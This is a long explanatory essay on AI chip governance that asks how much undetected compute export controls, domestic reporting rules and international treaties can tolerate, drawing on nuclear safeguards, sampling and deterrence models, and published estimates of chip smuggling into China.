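# How Much Undetected Compute Can AI Chip Governance Tolerate?

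## What does it mean to tolerate undetected compute?

AI chip governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) through rules on the hardware that runs it. The United States requires a licence to ship servers with advanced Nvidia chips to China. Domestic laws can require a company to report its largest computing jobs, and researchers have drafted treaties that would let states inspect one another's data centres. Some computing power, or compute, will escape notice under every such rule. A rule's tolerance is the largest amount of compute that can go undetected while the rule still achieves its purpose. This tolerance determines how thorough and expensive enforcement has to be.

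In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues imagine that inspectors have a foolproof system for checking 80% of a state's computing hardware, and ask how much the inspectors should worry about the other 20%. The researchers think the answer depends on why the states wanted the agreement, which could make such a gap politically reasonable or unreasonable. They also point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, because perfect certainty was never practical. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, came fairly close, but only after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of activity.

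This answer is sensible but of little use to a negotiator. It doesn't specify whether 20%, 5%, or 0.5% is acceptable, and no standard figure exists. A more specific answer requires knowing what the chips do, how they escape detection, and what the rule is for.

### The chips, and why governments regulate them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known set of AI predictions, explains that most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel. This is why AI chips do the work far better than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. They are mainly used for training, in which a model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and inference, in which the finished model runs for its users.

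The size of a training run is a count of operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single sum on two numbers with decimal points, like adding the prices of two items on a receipt. Large runs take so many of these that no single chip could finish one. As an illustration, suppose that an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would then keep one chip busy for nearly 8,000 years. About 32,000 chips working together would finish it in ninety days. (The illustration assumes that the chips lose no further time in communicating with one another, which is generous.)

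Governments could in principle regulate any of the three technical ingredients of an AI system, which are chips, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard case for regulating chips. Data and algorithms are information. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with finite capacity, so the capacity one person is using isn't available to anyone else, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it.

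Large numbers of chips are also easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. One can also count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good way to measure a country's talent for AI research. Very few firms can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government that can influence those firms can influence the whole supply.

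Governments want different things from this control. The United States' declared motive is military. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, spoke of keeping the technology from strengthening adversaries' armed forces. Others want to detect dangerous systems early, or to give rival states a way to restrain each other.

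Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the case for governing AI through chips has limits. Some specialised systems may be dangerous but need little compute, so rules on large quantities of chips would not cover them. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small data centres, which would make it much less conspicuous. Harack and colleagues assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency, because they want their conclusions to hold even in that unfavourable case.

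### Units and terms

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its published specifications. The chip counts are also uncertain, and most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for them span a factor of about two.

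Coverage is the share of the relevant chips that a verifier, the party doing the checking, knows about and can check. Ownership gives a first idea of how much coverage might be possible with little effort. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a verifier with their full cooperation could start by covering that share.

A claim that an agreement "covers 80%" can describe quite different situations, depending on how coverage is measured and which hardware is included. Suppose a state has 80 H100s, all under inspection, and 20 hidden TPUv7s. Coverage is 80% by number of chips but 63% by capacity, because the 20 TPUv7s have the capacity of 46 H100s. The choice of which hardware to include matters even more. Harack and colleagues write that negotiators might confine an agreement to the newest AI chips, add older generations, or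 also include the graphics cards in gaming computers, which would bring a huge number of chips into scope.

The remaining terms concern chips that a verifier does know about. Some proposals would put a function in or beside the chip that reports its location or limits what it can do. Similar hardware is already common, and in iPhones it keeps unauthorised applications from installing. But someone with physical access to the chip may want to defeat the function. Tamper resistance is how difficult and costly that would be. Tamper evidence is a weaker property, which means that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find afterwards, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle, but isn't prevented.

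Which of the two a rule needs depends on who holds the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts settings into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial ones, and argues that each calls for different defences. Tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but it is of little use if the owner won't let them in to check the seal. CNAS finds that commercial security features fall short in the hard cases because their designers did not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Harack and colleagues note, however, that most tamper-evident measures reveal nothing about the owner's secrets, so a state might accept them more readily than other kinds of inspection.

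### How compute escapes

A verifier can miss compute because nobody counted the chips, because somebody moved them after the count, or because the owner of counted chips lies about how they are used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement in nearly the same way, into finding existing chips, tracking new chips from the factory to monitored sites, and preventing violations at those sites. This division is useful because success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others.

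Uncounted chips are the hardest to reason about because evidence of them is, by nature, missing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners have no reason to advertise, but there are enough of them that a hidden cluster could be among them. Sastry and colleagues mention that a data centre could be built underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had shown this for a large AI cluster. Even a state that is hiding nothing could open every building on its list to inspectors and still be unable to prove that the list is complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a partial check for undeclared chips inside a declared building, which is to compare the electricity the site draws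 with what its declared chips should use.

Diversion means moving chips from an approved owner, place or use to a forbidden one. In a Los Angeles case, the Justice Department accuses Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) that one purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but according to the indictment, an associate of Lui's wrote to a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard system does, the shipment contained 216 chips that were in Malaysia on paper. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

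An on-site inspection may not reveal that chips are missing. In another case, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Maryland state centre's copy of the announcement, they allegedly used staged dummy servers, among other means, to mislead inspectors. An inspector who only counts servers could count dummies as real. This is presumably why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have inspectors check each chip's unique identifier as well as the number of chips.

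The last route needs no smuggling. The chips are in the right building and the serial numbers match, but the owner reports ordinary customer service while a forbidden training run is under way. Knowing the owner may not help, because owner and user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A power meter helps somewhat, but when Harack and colleagues wrote, even detailed power readings from inside a data centre did not reliably show what kind of work was running, even where the owner made no effort to disguise it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a worst-case bound on the unreported work that could hide behind a power reading that looks normal. With only the meter and a check on the declared number format,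 the bound is 1.16 on the paper's scale. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier is granted many further checks and assumptions. How well power monitoring works therefore depends on which of those checks are in place.

Someone who wants to break a rule will pick whichever of these routes is least guarded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore argues that a system of checks catches violations about as often as its weakest part does. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since it leaves out violators who take a little from several routes at once and cases where the least guarded route is very expensive. The argument still bears directly on the 80% and the 20%, because if the unwatched 20% of the hardware is large enough for the whole forbidden job, better checks on the watched 80% add almost nothing.

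### What counts as failure

Whether the unwatched part is "large enough" depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. An export control is meant to keep a rival behind, and it fails by degrees, since each chip that gets through makes the rival a little stronger. A domestic rule that makes developers report or license training runs above a certain size fails when one such run goes unseen. An agreement between states fails when the other states learn of a violation too late to respond.

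So "secure enough" means nothing until someone names the objective. A lock that fails in one case out of fifty might be excellent for the first purpose but worthless for the second.

With the original 20% undetected, the answers can differ widely. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI estimates that Meta's main AI laboratory alone was using at the end of 2025, and 200,000 of them are undetected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at over 15 million H100-equivalents. If the undetected chips were smuggled, they would be little more than 1% of that total, and an export control might well still work. At the working speed assumed earlier, however, the same chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two weeks. A domestic rule meant to catch every run of that size would have failed, and could miss about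 two runs a month.

For a treaty that forbids such a run, the two weeks are the important number, because the other states would have to notice the run, agree on what they had seen and act before it ended. The percentage alone is of little use to them. In a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the unseen fifth would need nearly five months for the same run, so inspectors would have about ten times as long to find it.

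## How is a tolerance calculated?

The inspectors in the last example needed to know how many chips were hidden and how long those chips would take to finish a forbidden run, and would also have wanted to know their chances of noticing in time. A complete target for a verifier has three parts: a quantity of compute, a deadline for noticing that it is missing, and a probability of noticing by then. Inspectors can use a target such as "a 90% chance of noticing within thirty days that 10,000 chips have gone missing" to decide how often to visit and how much to check. They can't plan inspections around "no more than 10,000 hidden chips" because it specifies only the quantity.

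Nuclear inspectors have worked with targets of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs, a job known as safeguards. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (last revised in 2022) describes a typical performance target as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a set period.

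### The nuclear precedent

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and for less enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in processing and are not the same as critical masses, which are the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction.

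The time part starts from what the IAEA calls conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium that is already metal would take seven to ten days. Plutonium oxide and similar compounds would take one to three weeks, used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has every factory it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time for transport and final assembly. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, explains that the agency's timeliness goals rest on whether it can detect the loss of a significant quantity within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. (Breakout time, the measure that dominated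 debate over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, is a close relative.)

An AI verifier could make similarly pessimistic assumptions. When estimating how long a cheat would need to train a model, it should assume that the hidden data centre is already built, the training code debugged and the data ready, because a competent cheat would do all of that before taking any chips.

Since no inspector can measure everything, the probability part largely comes down to sampling. The IAEA commonly uses three levels, at which the sample has a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of including at least one falsified item. Its formula for the number of items to check is

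n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

where N is the number of items on the site, β is the accepted chance of missing the violation, and D is the number of items a cheat would have to falsify to obtain the forbidden amount. As an illustration with AI hardware, suppose that a data centre declares 1,000 servers, and the owner may have swapped some of them for dummies.

| Chance that the sample includes a dummy | Servers to check if 10 are dummies | Servers to check if 100 are dummies |
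|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 3 |
| 50% | 67 | 7 |
| 90% | 206 | 23 |

Making the tolerance ten times as large cuts the inspection work needed for a 90% chance of detection about ninefold, which matters a lot to whoever pays for the inspections. The table also assumes that an inspector recognises every dummy she looks at. The IAEA warns that the real detection probability can be lower than the sampling level, because it also depends on how well the inspector's method identifies a falsified item. If she recognises each dummy only half the time, checking 206 servers gives her about a 66% chance of catching at least one of the ten dummies, down from 90%.

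### Are the nuclear targets strict enough?

Critics of the IAEA mostly argue that its quantities are too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, call the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible. They recall their proposal to cut both by a factor of about eight, which would reduce the plutonium value to roughly one kilogram.

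Moore explains that the agency hasn't changed the numbers because lower figures would require more inspections, and it is chronically short of money. Inspectors must come often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. Changing the figure has therefore become a political question among the member states. He concludes that if a state could divert enough for a weapon while staying under the official quantity, the system arguably has a gap, which its members should at least acknowledge and keep reviewing.

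Anyone who sets a tolerance for chips should expect the same pressure. It would be easy to base the tolerance on how much compute inspectors can afford to look for, and then present it as a technical judgment about how much compute is dangerous.

The IAEA also has to decide whether to apply the significant quantity to each facility or to the whole state. Its traditional inspection goal is to detect whether a given facility has lost a significant quantity. Ten facilities could each lose 7 kilograms of plutonium without any reaching the 8-kilogram mark, and the state would have 70 kilograms. Since the 1990s the agency has paid more attention to each state as a whole. Similarly, a tolerance of 1,000 chips per data centre would allow 100,000 undetected chips in a country with a hundred data centres.

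The worst known safeguards failures had little to do with these numbers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. A stricter significant quantity wouldn't have helped, since inspectors weren't measuring anything at the secret sites. States then strengthened the system, and Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version. That is encouraging, but there have been very few known attempts to cheat, and a violation that stayed hidden would not be in the record.

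### From chips to FLOP

A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium and compare the result with 8 kilograms. An AI verifier usually has to translate first, because she counts chips whereas rules on training are often written in FLOP. The conversion is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

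The H100 in the earlier illustration, with a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day. Ten thousand of these chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 29 days and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 290 days.

It is often simpler to count in chip-days. At this speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so a cheat could use 10,000 chips for 290 days or 100,000 chips for 29. The verifier can divide the same total by the number of days she needs to discover a hidden cluster, which gives the largest number of chips she can tolerate missing. That limit is about 32,000 chips if she is confident of discovering any hidden cluster within 90 days, and about 8,000 if she needs a year.

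These answers depend on the assumed utilisation and chip speed. At 30% utilisation, the 10,000 chips would need about 386 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the developer could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about twice as fast, and still reach 40% utilisation, they would need about 145 days. A verifier who follows the nuclear example should plan for the fast case, since overestimating the cheat's speed would lead to some extra inspections, while underestimating it could make the rule fail.

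### Where the analogy fails

Chips differ from plutonium in ways that change the calculation. First, a state that cheats can make up for having fewer chips by using them for longer. With half the chips, it can still train the same model, only later, whereas a state with half a significant quantity of plutonium is treated, for planning purposes, as having no bomb however long it waits. A limit on the number of hidden chips therefore also needs a limit on how long they stay hidden.

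Chips can also be reused. The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material once it is used up or too diluted to recover, because it is then no longer a threat. But a cluster that has finished a forbidden run can start another immediately. Eight kilograms of diverted plutonium is enough for roughly one bomb, whereas 10,000 diverted chips can complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP every ten months until they wear out.

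This also makes late detection harder. Nuclear work leaves particles that the IAEA can collect by wiping surfaces with cloth, but a computation leaves no such residue on the chip. If an owner misuses declared chips for a month and then returns them to ordinary work, an inspector who arrives the next day will find every serial number in its place. The inspector may find no evidence of the misuse unless someone kept trustworthy records of what the chips were doing.

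On the other hand, chips fall behind as newer ones arrive. Ten thousand H100s would have been a major cluster in 2023, but they are less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's world total. Plutonium from 1980, by contrast, is still dangerous, so it is at least possible for the IAEA to keep using the uranium quantities from its first glossary, published that year. How much the aging of chips helps depends on the rule. Old smuggled chips matter less each year under an export control, but they matter as much as ever under a ban on runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because ten thousand H100s can still reach that threshold in 290 days.

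Finally, the dispute over plutonium is about physics and engineering, and the competing values differ by a factor of about eight. No comparable fact determines the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Somebody has to choose it by guessing which models are dangerous, and the guess can be wrong by much more than a factor of eight.

### Stock, flow and single runs

Because chips accumulate and can be used again, "10,000 chips" could mean several different tolerances.

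A tolerance stated as a stock limits how much hidden compute may exist at one time. For example, a treaty might be safe as long as no member has more than 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents. A tolerance stated as a yearly flow limits how much compute may escape each year, which is the natural way to describe smuggling. A tolerance for one run limits the size, in FLOP, of a single undetected job.

The conversion formula connects the three, but they aren't interchangeable. For example, a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. Its owner could use that for one run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or twelve runs of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the rule forbids runs above 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, only the single large run breaks it, even though both options use the same chips and nearly the same yearly total.

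Flows are the easiest of the three to underestimate because the chips accumulate. Suppose that 10,000 H100s a year leak into a country at an even rate, and that all of them go into one training run as they arrive. The run would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about 15 months. After three years the country would have 30,000 chips, if none had failed, and could repeat the run in 96 days. A government that checked only whether smuggling had stayed within 10,000 chips a year would find the limit met every year, even though its rival's stock had tripled since the end of the first year.

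Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion with interim inventory checks, and for protracted diversion by checking whether the material accounts balance over the whole period. Chip inspectors would need both kinds of check, and the accounting period would have to be long because a server that went missing two years ago can still be running.

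### How likely must detection be?

It is tempting to demand near-certain detection, but deterrence may need much less. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if it gets caught, both compared with staying honest. If p is the probability of getting caught, the cheat can expect (1 − p)G − pL on average. Cheating stops paying when this is below zero, which is when

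p > G / (G + L)

If the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from cheating, a detection probability above 20% is enough to deter it. If the loss equals the gain, the verifier needs a probability above 50%, and if the loss is only a ninth of the gain, above 90%. The IAEA uses the same three percentages as its sampling levels, although it doesn't derive them this way. It expects better detection to deter more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable."

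The formula is better for finding out what deterrence depends on than for producing a number. One of its assumptions is that a cheat who gets caught loses the prize. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya uses a slightly different condition, taken from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating is deterred when the probability of detection, p, times the loss from getting caught, L, exceeds the expected gain. If the cheat keeps the whole gain, G, whether or not he is caught, p must exceed G/L. When L is four times G, this raises the required probability of detection from 20% to 25%, which hardly matters. When L equals G, it raises it from 50% to 100%, and when L is less than G, no amount of detection is enough.

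Whether a cheating state keeps its gain after being caught depends mostly on timing. If inspectors find the hidden cluster in the second week of a ten-month training run, other states can stop the run and the cheating state gains nothing. If they find it in the eleventh month, the state already has the trained model and can copy it. To deter equally well, slower detection has to be more probable, so a detection target must set the time and the probability together.

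The punishment also has to be credible. For a state with L four times G, the required detection probability doubles from 20% to 40% if other states act on only half of the violations they detect. If they act on one in five, the state only breaks even when detection is certain. Better sensors can't fix this, because a country that sells something everyone needs may reasonably expect to go unpunished even when its violation is detected.

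Nobody outside the government in question knows G or L, and the gain is the more worrying unknown. A government that believes advanced AI will permanently decide the balance of power may put G very high, and its decision depends on that belief even if the belief is mistaken. If a verifier assumes that L is four times G when the two are equal, she will aim for a 20% chance of detection when she needs more than 50%. The government's own estimate of p matters in the same way. Cankaya notes that a state can secretly test attacks on a replica of the verification equipment and use only those that work reliably. A system that catches 20% of attacks in an open trial might therefore catch far fewer of those a careful state chooses.

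The longer someone cheats, the more likely the verifier is to catch them. In Cankaya's threat model, the cheat wants to stay hidden, so being caught once ruins the whole effort. If each month of cheating carries an independent 20% risk of detection, the chance of being caught within six months is 74%. But the months are probably not independent, because a trick that fooled the inspectors in January is likely to fool them in June. The true figure could be anywhere between 20% and 74%.

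Baker adds a reason to want stronger verification than the bare minimum. When verification is weak, states have less to fear from cheating and more reason to fear that others are cheating, so some may break the agreement just to avoid being second. The formula leaves out this effect because it considers only a single state.

### False alarms

A verifier can raise the probability of detection by treating every odd power reading or mismatched record as a violation, but then she will also accuse honest states.

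The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a small value such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies its staff must investigate. Suppose that a treaty covers 500 data centres and that inspectors test each one every month. At a 1% false alarm rate, those 6,000 tests a year would produce about 60 false alarms. If one of the sites is cheating, and each test has a 50% chance of catching it, that site would add about six genuine alarms. Ten out of eleven alarms would then be false, and the guilty government could cite this record to dismiss an alarm at its own site.

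Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. His proposed system would record the network traffic of AI servers as cryptographic fingerprints and later recompute a random sample to check that it matches what the owner declared. A mismatch alone doesn't show its cause, which might be a covert violation, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. Deterrence weakens if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. He cites American claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

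Both halves of this argument fit into the deterrence condition. Successful excuses work like weak punishment. If other states accept an innocent explanation for half of the real violations, the required probability doubles. False accusations do their damage from the other side, because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest state faces a probability f of punishment for something it didn't do, the condition becomes

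p > (G + fL) / (G + L)

When L is four times G, a 10% risk of wrongful punishment raises the required probability from 20% to 28%. The risk may be higher than 10%. With sixty false alarms a year across the treaty, a state with many data centres would almost certainly have at least one, so punishing states on the first alarm would punish honest states as well as dishonest ones.

States can avoid many false accusations by checking an alarm again before accusing anyone. Cankaya wants them to test the system first, so that they know the typical false alarms and their causes. He also wants them to agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure that end in a clear finding of either technical error or malice. Suppose, for illustration, that this follow-up clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones. The sixty false alarms a year would fall to about one every twenty months,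 the six real ones would fall to between five and six a year, and about nine out of ten confirmed alarms would be real.

This is a great improvement, but it takes time, which leaves less time for detection. If a forbidden run needs 29 days and the follow-up takes three weeks, the first alarm must come in the first week. The owner also controls access to the building and has good reason to delay the follow-up. Cankaya leaves the details of the procedure open and asks experts on nuclear and chemical weapons inspections for ideas. He also asks what scale of covert evasion would be consequential, so even this fairly detailed engineering proposal lacks the first part of its target.

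### Would an agreement hold?

The deterrence condition treats the punishment as fixed. Between two AI powers, the main punishment might be that the agreement ends and the race resumes. Aarne and Petrie (2025) build a small model of this case in an appendix to *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (a proposed processor on the AI chip that would prove or restrict what the chip does).

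Two rival powers have an agreement to limit AI development. Each can keep to it or covertly break it. Once one side discovers a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows. The model has four quantities:

- U(C), the value of continued cooperation, which the authors set at 1.
- U(W), the value of winning the race, measured on the same scale.
- P(doom), the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI systems or a war between the powers. This has a value of 0, and so does losing the race.
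- P(W | D), the probability that the side which breaks the agreement first goes on to win, assuming that the race doesn't end in catastrophe.

A state has no reason to cheat as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth at most 1.5, as a compromise between states that always want more and states that are content with what they have. They put P(doom) at 10% or more. They support this partly with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also reason that the risk in an uncontrolled race would be higher than the overall risk. With these values, the agreement is stable if P(W | D) is below 0.74, so a state would have to believe its odds of winning by cheating were about three to one for cheating to be worthwhile.

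The authors find it plausible that fast detection would keep P(W | D) below 0.74. If the other side discovers a violation at once, the race starts almost level and P(W | D) stays near 0.5. The longer a violation goes unnoticed, the larger the cheat's head start, which comes from having enough hidden chips for long enough. But the model doesn't include compute, so it can't be used to calculate how many hidden chips would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.74. Somebody would have to estimate that number separately before the 0.74 could be turned into a tolerance for undetected compute.

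Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is also sensitive to its inputs. If P(doom) is 5%, the limit falls to 0.70. If P(doom) is 10% but winning is worth 2, the limit is 0.56, which leaves very little room above an even race. With winning still worth 2, P(doom) would have to be about a third to bring the limit back to roughly 0.75. An uncomfortable feature of the model is that agreements become more stable as both governments become more frightened.

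Assuming that losing the race is as bad as catastrophe also makes the agreement look better. The paper acknowledges that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If, for example, a state valued defeat at 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

The kind of agreement also matters. When chips only report what they do, Aarne and Petrie expect the other side to respond quickly to a violation, which keeps the odds near even. But both sides still have huge amounts of unrestricted compute, and the race that follows could be very fast. When chips enforce the rules themselves, cheating is harder, but a state that found a software flaw affecting many chips could unlock its own while its rival's stayed locked. Its chance of winning might then be well above 0.74.

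These calculations apply to states that have already signed. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join as another round of the same game, in which the leading power starts with better odds, and suggest that joining could make sense even for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. Under their example values, it would not, because the race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader and the agreement only 1. Joining would make sense only if the leader put the risk of catastrophe above one in six, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than an equal share.

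## How much smuggling can an export control survive?

The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China so that China has less computing power than it otherwise would. Smuggling weakens this control gradually, so it is worth stopping the next 1,000 chips no matter how many have already got through.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, made some chips easier to sell to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but attached conditions, partly to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Because that aim is relative, the tolerable rate of smuggling depends on how fast the United States and its partners add chips of their own. A leak of 200,000 chips a year is serious if they add one million a year, and minor if they add ten million.

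Smuggling is also only one of the ways in which China gets compute:

China's compute = domestic production + licensed imports + smuggled chips + rented foreign capacity

The same sum works for the compute China adds in a single year. If the United States will accept China adding a share s of what it and its partners add, then

tolerable smuggling = s × own additions − domestic production − licensed imports − new rentals

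As an illustration, suppose that the United States and its partners add 10 million H100-equivalents in a year and will accept China adding 15% as much, or 1.5 million. If Chinese factories supply 500,000, licensed imports 300,000 and new rentals 400,000, the control can survive 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If officials then license another 300,000, the tolerance for smuggling falls to zero, although the smugglers have done nothing new. If the new rentals stop instead, it rises to 700,000. (The 15% is a placeholder, since the January rule sets no such share for China's compute as a whole.)

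### How many chips have leaked?

Researchers have to estimate smuggling by scaling up from the cases that became public. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulated two smuggling routes, with inputs based on press reports where possible. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers use working cloud providers as fronts to buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, then re-export a portion. The median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a cross-check, the paper found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although it calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

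Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, so the researchers made one estimate of the total from diversion and another from resale.

On the supply side, the researchers listed the public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that total. The researchers reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25% of smuggling had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The median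 estimate was 530,000.

The detection rate matters most in this calculation. If the 282,000 all reached China and made up 80% of the smuggling, the total would be about 350,000. If they made up 10%, it would be 2.8 million.

At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. They then averaged the simulated results from both ends, giving more weight to the supply end. They acknowledge that averaging narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were independent. Both estimates rely on some of the same cases and news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

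*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. That is well inside Epoch AI's interval, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if the two estimates were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work. The results are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro case became public.

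Firmer evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had been diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the manufacturers' price for an H100 in Epoch AI's list of cases, those shipments would be about 540 chips, or less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS considers it almost certain that its findings understate the true volume.

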